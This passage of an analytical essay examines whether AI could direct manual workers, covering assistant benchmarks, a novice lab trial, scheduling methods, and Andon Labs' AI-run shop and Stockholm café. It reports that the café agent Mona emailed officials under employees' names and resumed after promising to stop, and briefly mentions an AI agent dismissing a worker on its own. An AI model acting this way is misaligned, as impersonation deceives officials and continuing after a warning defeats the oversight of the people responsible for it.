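Current models also miss plainly visible errors. In one of Liu and colleagues' videos, a person making a pizza in a mug reaches for the sauce, and the assistant should warn her to use marinara rather than salsa. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 congratulated her for picking up the pizza sauce and told her to add two tablespoons. An older Qwen model told her to start the microwave. Across the whole test, Gemini 3 Pro scored 33.0 out of 100 for routine instructions but 20.2 for pointing out errors and 23.1 for correcting them.

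In tests by Liu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro failed to speak at about 35% of the moments when it should have, and spoke at about half of the moments when it should have stayed silent. They write that it missed 22% of the interventions it should have made, but that figure is a share of all the moments they tested, including those when silence was correct.

In real work, errors are rarer than in such tests, so false alarms would be a bigger problem. Suppose the technician makes a mistake at 20 of every 1,000 checks, and the AI catches 90% of mistakes but wrongly objects to 10% of correct actions. It would raise 18 justified alarms and 98 false ones, so about five in six alarms would be false. She would soon learn to ignore them. If the AI objected less often, it would catch fewer mistakes, unless it asked her to hold the part up to the camera before deciding whether to object.

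Errors also accumulate. Liu and colleagues normally gave the models a correct record of the earlier dialogue. When Doubao had to rely on its own earlier remarks instead, it wrongly stayed silent at 51% of the tested moments, up from 6%. Similarly, an AI that has wrongly recorded the second valve as closed may give the technician instructions that would be right only if it were closed.

### A trial with 153 novices

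These tests replayed recordings, so nobody could act on the advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which people did real laboratory work. The researchers describe it as the largest and longest randomised trial of AI help for novices in a physical laboratory. They wanted to know whether language models could help beginners acquire laboratory skills that someone might misuse. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five biology tasks, and each could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants received goals but no procedures, and had to choose their materials from a list that included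 irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI considerably lowering or considerably raising the success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 40% would succeed with AI and 19% without it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

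Hong and colleagues therefore pooled results across the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. That result narrowly missed statistical significance, although the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. More of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. AI most plausibly gave a modest benefit, but the trial does not establish this.

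Participants used the AI through a browser on a laptop or phone. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about one every ten minutes of a session. By comparison, the agent that Zhao and colleagues built spoke about three times a minute when it followed the coffee-style recordings. Forty percent of participants never uploaded a picture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

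The trial is a weak test of continuous direction by an AI that watches through a camera. A novice who types a question must first realise that something may be wrong, then describe it in words she may not know. The technician with the crooked bolt would not have asked anything. Stopping to type also interrupts the work, and one scientist in *Beyond the Desk* wished he could ask an AI on the spot instead of walking to a computer. The models in the trial also did not set the order of work or check each step as it happened, and participants could ignore them.

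One of the trial's findings still applies, however. In a task that involved choosing and assembling genetic material, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. A camera and an earpiece would have delivered the advice faster without correcting these errors. The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues note that more specialised systems have since reduced such errors.

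### Step-by-step guidance in assembly and cleanrooms

Guidance has done better when the procedure was already known. *Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly* (2026) compared an augmented-reality system with a paper manual, the current standard. Its 28 participants assisted in a two-part simulated knee operation. Each part involved 25 to 30 components and took 15 to 40 minutes. The system presented one step at a time, labelled the components to pick up and showed animations of how they fitted together. Participants finished significantly faster with it (p = 0.001). The type of guidance accounted for about 11% of the variation in time that other factors did not explain, which is usually considered a medium effect. Participants said that seeing only the relevant information kept them from feeling overloaded.

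Lin and colleagues report a larger improvement with APEX, which checks the work as well as giving instructions. They compared experts with two groups of novices, one using the headset and the other using only the operating manuals. On the plasma etching machine, novices with manuals often hesitated, did steps in the wrong order or failed to finish, while those with APEX worked about as productively as a typical experienced user. In spin-coating, which spreads a liquid into a thin film by spinning the surface underneath, the novices with APEX reached the target thickness on their first attempt. Those with manuals produced films far from the target thickness or no continuous film.

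Lin and colleagues were testing their own system, and they compared it with a manual, which is easy to outperform. APEX also shows novices recordings of experts performing each step, which it has matched to the written procedure. A third group with only these recordings would have shown how much of the improvement came from the AI and how much from watching an expert. The recordings may account for much of it, since participants in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube highly.

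### When the AI plans the experiments

In these comparisons, people already knew how to do the job and the software passed that knowledge on. An AI that directs work on new machines would also have to devise the method, as APEX did in a second set of experiments. It suggested which spinning speed and concentration to try, based on measurements of film thickness. Researchers reached the target thickness after two measurements instead of the 12 in a full search. An experienced engineer might also have needed fewer than 12, so the saving over ordinary practice is probably smaller than sixfold.

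The harder project was a soft, very thin probe for recording signals from brain cells. Its outer layers are made of a rubbery material that the usual manufacturing methods tend to damage. APEX predicted that applying the top layer as a liquid would dissolve the layer below, so it proposed making the top layer separately, floating it free and moving it into place. When the free-standing layer proved hard to transfer, APEX had the researchers move it with silicone rubber instead. The finished probes recorded signals from single neurons in living tissue.

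Here the AI learned from the result of each physical attempt, so it could correct a plan that sounded reasonable but did not work. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes a similar system, LabOS, in early tests at Stanford and Princeton. LabOS compares video from a scientist's glasses with the written procedure and points out lapses in technique. Wang, whose Princeton laboratory is testing it, argues that however many AI scientists gave people orders, nobody could verify their ideas without a connection to the physical experiment.

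Skilled researchers made the probes and gave APEX feedback on its plans, so this was closer to collaboration than to directing an untrained worker. None of these studies has yet combined an AI that invents a procedure with a novice who carries it out. That would be difficult because neither the AI nor the novice could recognise a bad result from experience. If a film tore, the AI would have to work out whether its plan or the novice's handling was at fault.

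### What a worker still has to practise

Instruction can replace a worker's knowledge of which part comes next, what setting to enter and what a finished step should look like. It can also replace some judgement by eye, if the camera is good enough and the AI has learned from examples. This covers a large part of the pump job and most of spin-coating, where a machine does the spinning and success depends heavily on the settings. That may be why APEX's novices did so well at spin-coating.

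Skills that depend on continuous feedback from the hands are harder to teach. A person squeezing a dropper adjusts her grip many times before anyone could finish telling her to squeeze less. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the first task was to measure small volumes of liquid with errors of no more than 5%. So few novices managed this at first that, from the second day, the organisers let people move on with errors of up to 10%. Participants could read about the technique or ask an AI to explain it, but they still had to practise it.

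But practice may take less time than experts assume. Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn from a mentor how to avoid contamination and recognise healthy cells. Yet more than half of the participants with only the internet succeeded. They had eight weeks, unlimited attempts and plenty of video.

Unwritten know-how falls between the two kinds of skill. A recording may capture an expert's habit of pausing before opening a valve, and an AI could then turn that habit into an instruction. APEX tries to do this by matching expert recordings to steps. But a recording does not show why the expert paused. If she was listening for a change in the pump's sound, a novice who copies the pause without listening gains nothing. *EgoInstruct* leaves extracting such tips from teaching sessions to future work.

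Engineers could also change the job so that it depends less on manual skill. A guide sleeve that holds each bolt straight would have prevented the technician's crossed thread, and a wrench that recorded how force built up during each turn might have revealed it. Such tools take time to design and make, so at first an AI would have to give the most delicate jobs to people who already had that skill.

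## How an AI would assign and order the work of many people

A planner who gives the delicate jobs to people who already have the skill has to consider the whole crew, because someone who takes one job is not free for another. Mathematicians call the simplest version the assignment problem. The planner has as many workers as jobs, knows how long each worker would take to do each job, and gives each worker a different job to minimize the total hours.

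### Three workers and three jobs

Suppose Ana, Ben and Caz work at the data centre, and the AI has estimated how many hours each would need for jobs A, B and C.

| | Job A | Job B | Job C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Ben | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Caz | 7 | 8 | 8 |

An obvious method is to go through the jobs in turn and give each one to the fastest person who is still free. Ana gets A, which takes her four hours. Caz gets B and finishes it in eight hours, where Ben would need nine. That leaves Ben with C, which takes him ten hours, so the total is 22 hours.

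The best assignment gives Ana job B, Ben job A and Caz job C, for a total of 6 + 5 + 8 = 19 hours. Ana is faster than Ben at both A and B, but she saves three hours on B and only one on A, so she is more useful on B. The AI minimises the sum of h(i,j) × x(i,j) over all workers and jobs, where h(i,j) is the time worker i needs for job j, and x(i,j) is 1 if that worker gets that job and 0 otherwise. Each worker's x values must add up to 1, and so must each job's.

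Three workers can share out three jobs, one each, in six ways, so the AI could compare them all. Twenty workers and 20 jobs allow about 2.4 quintillion assignments. Harold Kuhn published a method in 1955 that finds the best one without trying them all, and an ordinary laptop can now do this for thousands of workers. This part of management does not need advanced AI. Estimating how well each worker would do each job is harder, especially when the workers are newcomers who have never done any of the jobs.

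### When one job has to wait for another

Now suppose job A is preparing the base for a pump and job C is installing the pump, so C cannot start until A is finished. Job B is wiring the lights in another building and can be done at any time. Under the 19-hour plan, Ben spends five hours on A, Caz then spends eight on C, and the work finishes after 13 hours.

If Ana does A, Ben does B and Caz does C, the crew works 21 hours in total, two more than before. But Ana finishes A after four hours, so Caz finishes C after 12, and the whole job is done an hour sooner than before.

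In project planning, the critical path is the longest chain of jobs that must be done one after another, and its length determines the earliest time the project can finish. Here it is A followed by C. Moving Ana to A shortens that path by an hour. The move also makes B take three hours longer, but this doesn't delay the project, because Ben still finishes B after nine hours, three hours before Caz finishes C.

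Which plan is better depends on the cost of an hour of delay, which someone has to tell the AI. If an hour of labour costs w and an hour of delay costs d, the first plan costs 19w + 13d and the second costs 21w + 12d. The second plan is quicker, and it is cheaper when d is more than 2w. At a wage of $30 an hour, that means each hour of delay must cost more than $60, which is likely when expensive chips can't be used until they have cooling and unlikely when the job is repainting a car park. An AI told only to minimise labour would choose the slower plan in both cases.

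The rules affect the plan as much as the goal does. If the AI may give one person two jobs, Ana can do A and then B while Caz does C. That takes 18 hours of labour and finishes after 12 hours, which beats both other plans. It also gives Ana a ten-hour day and leaves Ben with nothing to do. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether Ben could be useful elsewhere and whether the site has to pay him anyway.

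The table also leaves out the time it takes to hand work over. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as an ordered series of steps and add time whenever work passes from one worker's job to another's. If Caz needed two hours to find out how Ana had prepared the base, the quick plan would finish after 14 hours. If Ana installed the pump herself and Caz wired the lights, the work would finish after 13 hours. An AI that had watched Ana through her camera might brief Caz in minutes. Quicker handovers would let a site divide work into narrower jobs, and so use newcomers who can do only one of them.

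### Absences and late parts

Suppose the AI chooses the quick plan and Caz does not turn up, leaving Ana and Ben to do three jobs. The fastest solution is for Ana to do A and then C while Ben does B. This takes 13 hours, only one hour longer than planned, but Ana would have to work the whole time. If the AI has a rule that nobody works more than ten hours, it gives A and B to Ana and C to Ben. Each works ten hours, and the work finishes after 14 hours.

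If everyone turns up but the pump will arrive seven hours late, Caz cannot start C before the seventh hour, so the work finishes after 15 hours whether A takes four hours or five. The quick plan no longer saves time, so the AI should go back to the 19-hour plan, which uses two fewer hours of labour. If the light fittings for B are up to three hours late instead, the AI can keep the quick plan, because B has three hours to spare.

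The best plan also depends on when news of a problem arrives. If the AI is told about the pump when Ana is already halfway through A, sending her to B and having Ben take over would waste time on walking and explanations. A good planner takes this lost time into account and sometimes keeps a plan that is no longer ideal. Much of the benefit of the real-time tracking that Forethought envisages would come from detecting problems sooner. A foreman who visits the site at noon may learn only then that Ana is two hours behind, whereas the AI could detect the delay at nine and postpone the crane.

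Real sites have thousands of jobs, and many of them need several people or share a machine. Nobody knows an efficient method that always finds the best schedule for problems of this kind, so planning software produces schedules that are good but not necessarily the best. More computing power would help somewhat, but a schedule within a few per cent of the best is of little use if the estimates behind it are off by half.

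### Software that already assigns work

Companies already use software to make many decisions about who does which task and when. Uber collects ride requests over a few seconds and matches them to drivers as a batch, so one passenger may get a more distant driver if this shortens the waiting overall. In warehouses, software groups orders whose items are stored close together and sends each picker along a route, often with spoken instructions through a headset. Shops use programs that predict the number of customers from past sales and draw up shifts that allow for staff availability and breaks.

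These systems work well because the jobs are similar and the records are plentiful. A dispatch program can estimate the length of a taxi ride from millions of earlier rides, but it has no such data for the first installation of a new pump. The programs also depend on people to report anything unusual and to recruit the workforce.

A language model could take over some of that. If Caz writes, "My child is ill and I can't start before noon," the model can turn the message into a rule (no work for Caz before noon) and rerun an ordinary scheduling program. It can also ask the supplier whether the pump could come sooner, offer to pay for faster delivery, and advertise for another fitter if Caz is often absent. The scheduling program can still solve the assignment problem, since the old methods do this more reliably than language models.

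### A shop and a café with AI managers

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company, tests AI agents by giving them real tools and real money. In April 2026 it opened two businesses in which an AI manages human staff. One is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reported that Luna spent about $13,000 in the opening weeks and had authority over stock, prices, opening hours, supplier contracts and which two employees to hire. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) found that those employees greet customers and restock the shelves.

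Andon Labs formally employs the two workers and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). The company said that, "for now," nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. This protects the staff, but it also means the trial does not test whether people would stay with an AI manager whose mistakes could cost them their wages.

Luna managed to advertise the jobs, hold interviews and hire people, but it was less successful at scheduling them. KTVU mentions problems with the employees' schedules, and AllMind AI's *An AI built a boutique with $100,000*, a short news summary, describes a scheduling failure on the opening weekend that left the shop without staff. Luna had only two workers to schedule, so the failure is unlikely to have happened because the problem was mathematically difficult. A conventional rota program would have flagged an empty shift, and connecting Luna to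 one might well have prevented the failure.

The other business is a café in Stockholm that a Gemini-based agent called Mona has managed since mid-April. Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?* reports that Andon Labs told Mona to try to run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the details itself and ask for new tools if it needed them. Euronews (2026), citing the company, adds that Mona obtained permits, designed the menu, found suppliers and recruited the staff. Two baristas make the coffee, and Mona messages them instructions on Slack, sometimes in the middle of the night.

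Much of the café's setup depended on what the agent, Mona, could access from a computer. The Croatian report *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*, published by tportal, says that Mona could not use BankID, the digital ID that Swedish businesses rely on, so it chose partners that did not require it. For this reason it signed a three-year electricity contract without comparing prices. When it applied for an outdoor seating permit, it sent the police a sketch of a street it had never seen, and they returned the application for correction. It also emailed officials under the names of Andon Labs employees, apparently because it thought officials would take a real person more seriously. After a warning it promised to stop, but then did it again under another employee's name.

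### Why the café lost money

By May the café had made about $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of just over $21,000, although Republic World notes that much of the spending went on one-time setup costs. Futurism reported that Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for the small café, and on some days missed the deadline for ordering bread. Andon Labs attributes these mistakes to the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. When an old order drops out of that window, the agent has no record of having placed it.

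That explains duplicate orders, which could be fixed with a stock-control database that keeps the record permanently, but it does not explain orders for unsuitable items. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff said they could not cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches because fresh ones were going off. The baristas displayed its strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

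The eggs also illustrate a risk that Demirer and colleagues analyse. When an AI completes several steps in a row and a person checks only the final result, the firm does less checking, but each added step lowers the chance that the result is right. If an AI gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, about 23% of five-step sequences will contain a mistake. Mona decided what the café needed and placed the order, and the staff could object only afterwards. Requiring a barista to approve unfamiliar purchases would have taken a few minutes and prevented the egg order.

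Poor buying is probably not the main reason for the losses, because napkins and eggs are cheap compared with the sales the café failed to make. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reported in November that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, it paid at least as much for the text the model processed as it took in from customers. Cheaper AI would reduce that cost, but ten purchases would still hardly cover a barista's daily wage. Many new cafés fail under human managers too, and Andon Labs did not open a second café with a human manager for comparison.

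The same family of models had done well in a simulation. Sherwood News reported that Gemini 3 Pro finished a simulated year of running a vending machine with $5,478, more than any other model tested up to then. The simulated agent emails suppliers and deals with late deliveries and dishonest sellers, but it has no staff to manage, and a formula that includes the price, the weather and the day of the week decides how many customers buy. It therefore needed to know less about a particular place to succeed. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that none of the company's earlier agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from employees. They handled small tasks well but planned badly over longer periods and tended to please customers at the expense of profit. One agent sold credit for later purchases at its happy-hour price, which amounted to borrowing from customers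 on very bad terms.

These trials are small, with each manager directing two people, so they provide little evidence about a building site where 500 people depend on one another. They do show that current models can carry out most individual management tasks, from writing an advertisement to signing a contract. The models are weak at remembering what they have done, and they have too little information about the place they manage. The memory problem is largely one of engineering, and better models have already improved quickly on long tasks. Cameras would help give the models more information about the place.

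### Hiring and dismissing people

An AI that directs thousands of newcomers must first find them and learn enough about each one to fill in the table of hours. When Mona was recruiting, for example, it rejected applicants with doctorates and engineering experience because they had too little practice making coffee, which is sensible if the job needs someone who can start at once. It first invited candidates to meet it at the café, then switched to telephone interviews.

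The evidence on the interviews themselves is much better. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) ran a field experiment with a recruitment company that was filling customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to be interviewed by a human recruiter, to be interviewed by a voice AI, or to choose between the two. Human recruiters then assessed every interview, together with a standardised test, and decided whom to hire.

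Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers, were 18% more likely to start work, and were 17% more likely to be in the job a month later. Jabarian and Henkel calculated all three figures as shares of everyone who applied, so those who started stayed at about the same rate in both groups. The AI interviews led to more hires without a visible loss of quality over the first month. The transcripts suggest that this was because the AI drew out more of the information that recruiters use. When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI, although about 5% of those it interviewed ended the conversation because they did not want to talk to a machine.

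People made every decision in the experiment, so it does not cover the whole of hiring. The jobs also consist largely of talking, so an interview is almost a sample of the work. An interview would be a worse test of whether someone can start a bolt straight. For physical jobs, an AI might learn more by giving applicants a short paid task and watching them do it.

An AI manager may also dismiss people. In August 2026, *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* (פוהורילס, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site Ynet, reported that an AI agent in San Francisco had dismissed a human worker rather than only recommending the dismissal. Laws on automated management may restrict this, and an AI manager that readily replaces people also loses what it has learned about how they work.

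### Marketplaces where agents hire people

An AI may need someone for only ten minutes, to photograph a building or collect a parcel. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for such tasks. People list their skills, location and hourly rate, and an agent can search the listings and book someone through a software connection, or post a task with a fixed payment. The agent is a customer, so it does not have to manage a permanent workforce.

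Early demand was low. Reece Rogers, who signed up soon after the launch to write about the site for *Wired*, earned nothing, and the tasks he found were mostly publicity for AI companies. People can also tell an agent what to post, so a task on the site is weak evidence that an AI decided on its own that it needed human help.

Marketplaces of this kind suit errands that an agent can describe in a few lines and check from a photograph. They are less suited to most work on a building site, where someone connecting a pump, for example, has to know what the last person did, and the agent would have to brief a stranger each time. If the briefing takes an hour and the job takes ten minutes, keeping the same people on the crew saves time. A marketplace could still supply a fitter for an afternoon when Caz is absent.

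### Knowledge that a planner lacks

Friedrich Hayek raised a more general difficulty in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that much of the knowledge an economy uses is about particular times and places, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. No central office has these facts, because they are scattered among the people on the spot and change constantly. Hayek concluded that those people should make the decisions, learning what they need to know about everyone else from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise without needing to know why.

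The eggs are a small example of Hayek's point. The baristas knew that the café had no stove, but Mona, the manager that ordered the eggs, did not. They told Mona when the matter came up, and could have done so earlier if it had asked. A camera in the kitchen would also have shown that there was no stove. An AI can talk with every worker at once, which no planning office in Hayek's day could do. Sensors and conversation could therefore collect a good deal of the local knowledge he had in mind.

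Collecting this information is harder when people have a reason to withhold it. Suppose the AI fills in the table by asking workers, and Ana says job B would take her nine hours when it would really take six. Based on her answer, the AI gives her job A, which takes her four hours. Ben then spends nine hours on B instead of five on A, and the crew works 21 hours in total instead of 19. The AI could detect this by comparing Ana's answers with recordings of similar jobs. But if workers learn that working faster brings them more work, they may slow down while being recorded, which would make the recordings misleading too.

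Some knowledge does not exist until somebody acts. Andon Labs opened an AI-run café in Stockholm and learned how many people would keep buying coffee there after the novelty wore off, which nobody could have found out by asking baristas. Even a planner with perfect sensors would have to run such experiments, and would need a way to stop those that fail.

However, an AI could avoid gathering every fact in one place by running a copy for each crew. Each copy would keep track of local details, such as the sticking valve and the missing ladder, and pass on only what other crews need, such as when the pump will be ready. Human firms already delegate this way. If copies of one system had the same goals and reported honestly, they might pass on information with less distortion than people do, since they would have no careers to protect. Mona's emails under other people's names are a reason not to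 assume they would meet those conditions.

### Running a firm and running an economy

Prices could produce the 19-hour assignment without any table. Suppose the site offers a fixed payment for each job, equal to five hours' wages for A, eight for B and nine for C, and each worker picks the job that pays most after subtracting wages for the hours it takes them. Ana would gain one hour's pay on A, two on B and nothing on C, so she takes B. Ben would break even on A and lose an hour's pay on B or C, so Ben takes A. Caz takes C, the only job that offers Caz a gain. This is the best assignment, and the workers reach it without telling each other how fast they are.

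Somebody still has to find the right payments, for instance by raising the offer for any job that nobody takes. The payments also don't reflect that C must wait for A. To get the quicker plan, the site would have to add a bonus of more than two hours' wages for each hour saved on A, the same threshold as before. On a large site, with thousands of jobs that depend on one another and a plan that changes daily, setting such bonuses would take more work than giving instructions.

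Ronald Coase used this kind of comparison in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) to explain why companies exist. Finding prices and agreeing contracts costs something, so a company organises work by instruction when that is cheaper and buys from others when it is not. AI direction would make instruction cheaper, which favours larger firms. But it would also make bargaining cheaper, as software does for the restaurant in *Manna*, so it is unclear whether AI managers would lead to bigger companies or to more trade between small ones. Forethought's estimate of the gains from better management concerns gains inside firms and does not depend on which of these happens.

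Planning a whole economy requires comparing the value of different people's projects, which a firm can mostly avoid. The data centre's owner can tell its AI how much a delay would cost. But if a hospital needs the same electricians, someone has to decide how much finishing the data centre sooner is worth compared with finishing an operating theatre sooner. This can't simply be measured, because the people affected disagree about it. In a market, the electricians tend to go to whoever will pay more, which settles the question but favours those with more money. A central planner would need another way to decide, and would have to persuade people to go where it assigned them.

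The special economic zones in *AI 2027* use high wages to attract workers from the rest of the economy and instructions to coordinate them once they arrive. The planner can also learn from the wages what those workers would have to give up to come, which its cameras cannot show.

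## How much more directed workers could produce

Davidson and Hadshar reach their guess of a tenfold rise in output by multiplying three smaller guesses. They guess that AI direction would make workers about twice as productive, that better organisation would make firms about three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers would roughly double as people left office jobs. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds down to "about 10X".

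Extra workers raise total output without making anyone more productive. The other two factors imply that each worker would produce about six times as much as now, and this is the number to compare with experiments on instruction and management.

### The twofold gain from better workers

People who do the same job for the same employer differ in how much they produce. To estimate by how much, Forethought first uses a 1983 review by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which covers mostly manual jobs. In the review, the standard deviation of output, a measure of how far people typically are from the average, is about 20% of average output. If output follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), a worker three standard deviations above the average produces 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 times as much as the average worker. Forethought puts this worker at the 99.97th percentile. The correct figure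 is the 99.87th, or about one worker in 740, but the error does not affect the 1.6.

A second study, *It does not matter how hard you work* (Sheveleva, Jones and Harris, 2023), analysed 2.6 million records from a British retailer's warehouse, where 540 people moved delivered goods into storage. After allowing for the type of goods and the time of day, it found that lasting differences in output between workers had a standard deviation of 0.22 on a logarithmic scale. A worker three standard deviations above the middle would therefore produce e^(3 × 0.22), or about 1.9, times as much as a typical worker. Forethought rounds this up to 2 because AI might find better methods than today's best workers use.

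How much more directed workers could produce depends heavily on how productive a typical worker could become. In the same warehouse, someone at the 90th percentile was 1.9 times as productive as someone at the 10th. If the spread is similar above and below the middle, bringing a typical worker up to the 90th percentile would raise her output by only about 40%, since the square root of 1.9 is about 1.4. Forethought also cites US labourers' pay, which ranges from $13 to $26 an hour. The top of that range is twice the bottom but only a third above the midpoint, and pay also varies for reasons unrelated to output, such as local living costs.

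More complex jobs leave more room for improvement. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, estimated that the standard deviation of workers' output, excluding sales, was 19%, 32% and 48% of the average in jobs of low, medium and high complexity. A worker three standard deviations above the average would therefore produce about 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4 times as much as the average worker. This makes a twofold gain more plausible for someone who repairs pumps than for someone who unloads boxes.

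### The threefold gain from better firms

Productivity varies more between firms than between workers. The usual measure for firms is total factor productivity, the output a firm gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Forethought calculates from three studies that a firm two standard deviations above the average is between 1.7 and 3.7 times as productive as the average, and it settles on about 3. It uses two standard deviations for firms instead of three because AI could improve planning quickly but would take longer to improve equipment.

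US factory data allow a rough check. *Opening the Black Box* (Blackwood, Cunningham and colleagues, 2022) reports that a manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile of its industry is about 2.9 times as productive as one at the 10th. If the logarithm of productivity follows a bell curve, those two points are 2.56 standard deviations apart. Each standard deviation then multiplies productivity by 2.9^(1/2.56), or about 1.5, and two multiply it by about 2.3. Using 2.3 instead of 3 lowers the total from 12 to about 9.

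### How much the total could vary

| Case | Better workers | Better firms | More manual workers | Output per worker | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Forethought's figures | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| High | 2 | 3.7 | 2 | 7.4 | 14.8 |

Because the factors multiply, modest errors in each compound into a large error in the total. If all three were 25% too high, the total would be almost twice what it should be.

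Even the low case is optimistic. It assumes no growth in the manual workforce, but it also assumes that the typical firm catches up with one that currently outperforms about 98% of its rivals, and that the typical worker produces as much as someone two and a half standard deviations above the average. A cautious estimate would be based on how much of these gaps AI direction could close.

### Which differences between workers instruction can remove

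The spread in output between workers shows how much better the best are, but not whether the others would catch up if an AI told them what to do. One of the note's authors acknowledged in reply to a reader that it was unclear whether instruction alone could raise workers to that level.

Some of the spread comes from knowledge, which an AI could pass on, and some from strength, dexterity and stamina, which it could not. If knowledge accounts for half of the variance in output (the square of the standard deviation), the standard deviation due to knowledge is 0.2 × √0.5, or 14% of average output. Giving everyone the knowledge of the best-informed worker, three standard deviations up, would then raise average output by 42% instead of 60%. If knowledge accounts for only a quarter, the gain is 30%.

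Differences in effort are harder to judge. An AI that watched people all day might get them to work harder, though a strict foreman can do that too. Incentives do not make everyone equally productive. The warehouse staff Sheveleva and colleagues studied earned bonuses for output above a threshold, but their productivity still differed a good deal.

The type of goods affected productivity even more than the worker did. The average worker was 4.6 times as productive with goods at the easy end of the range as with goods at the hard end. An AI might raise output a little by matching workers to the goods that suit them, since the data suggest that some workers are relatively better at certain tasks. But it could not achieve a 4.6-fold gain this way, because somebody would still have to handle the hard goods.

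This result also casts doubt on studies that did not record who got which task. Managers at the warehouse worried that employees were trying to influence which goods the delivery drivers brought them. Where some workers succeed at this, a researcher who sees only their output will mistake easy work for skill and overestimate how much workers differ.

### Why some firms are more productive

*What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) surveys research on productivity gaps between firms and finds many causes. Some lie in production practices, which a firm can at least partly control, and others in its operating environment. AI direction would mostly affect the practices. An AI manager could copy a good firm's maintenance schedule within a week, for example, but not its location or its newer machines.

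Price differences exaggerate the productivity gaps between firms. Researchers often know a plant's revenue but not how many items it made, so they measure what *Productivity and Misallocation* calls revenue productivity, which is efficiency multiplied by price. If two firms each make 1,000 pumps a month with the same staff and machines, but one has a famous name and charges 50% more, that firm looks 50% more productive. AI could not give every firm that advantage, because firms can't all charge more than each other. Blackwood and colleagues correct their figures for industry-wide price changes, but not for price differences between plants in the same industry.

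Their figures also count materials and energy as inputs, which makes a 2.3-fold gap look even less like a difference in management. Suppose steel is half the cost of making a bracket, and every plant gets the same number of brackets from a tonne. To be 2.3 times as productive overall, a plant would have to get 2.3², or 5.3, times as many brackets from its workers and machines. Good management alone seems unlikely to achieve this. Some of the gap probably reflects different products, higher prices or mistakes in the data, such as under-reported hours that make a plant look efficient.

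Forethought may also count good workers twice. Blackwood and colleagues' productivity figures measure labour only in hours, so a plant with highly skilled staff appears better run. *Job Tasks, Worker Skills, and Productivity*, a later paper by the same group, finds that differences in tasks, skills and occupations explain a substantial share of the productivity gaps between plants. If better workers account for a factor of 1.3 in a threefold gap between firms, better organisation accounts for 3 ÷ 1.3, or about 2.3. Multiplying this by the twofold gain from better workers gives a combined gain of about 4.6 times instead of 6.

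Moving resources between firms is another way to organise production better. Hsieh and Klenow (2008), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, calculated what would happen if capital and labour were allocated between plants about as efficiently as in the United States. Total factor productivity in manufacturing would rise by 30–50% in China and 40–60% in India, on top of any improvement inside the plants. But this is at most a factor of 1.6, even assuming that workers and machines can move freely across a country's whole manufacturing sector. The United States offers less room for such gains because the gaps in efficiency between its plants are smaller.

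### David Manheim's objection that the estimate is too low

The researcher David Manheim made the opposite criticism of the worker estimate. He objected to its assumption that output follows a bell curve, in which extremely good workers are very rare. If the distribution has a fat tail, extreme values are much more common, and the best workers could be many times better than the average. Benjamin Todd, who writes about careers and AI, replied that the studies he had seen usually found bell curves, even when they measured output objectively, though they might miss effects such as a worker's influence on team morale.

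Manheim answered that such studies measure the wrong thing. Cooks differ little in how many dishes they prepare but enormously in results such as profit. He thought findings about manual workers would change if researchers also considered quality, consistency and the ability to scale up production.

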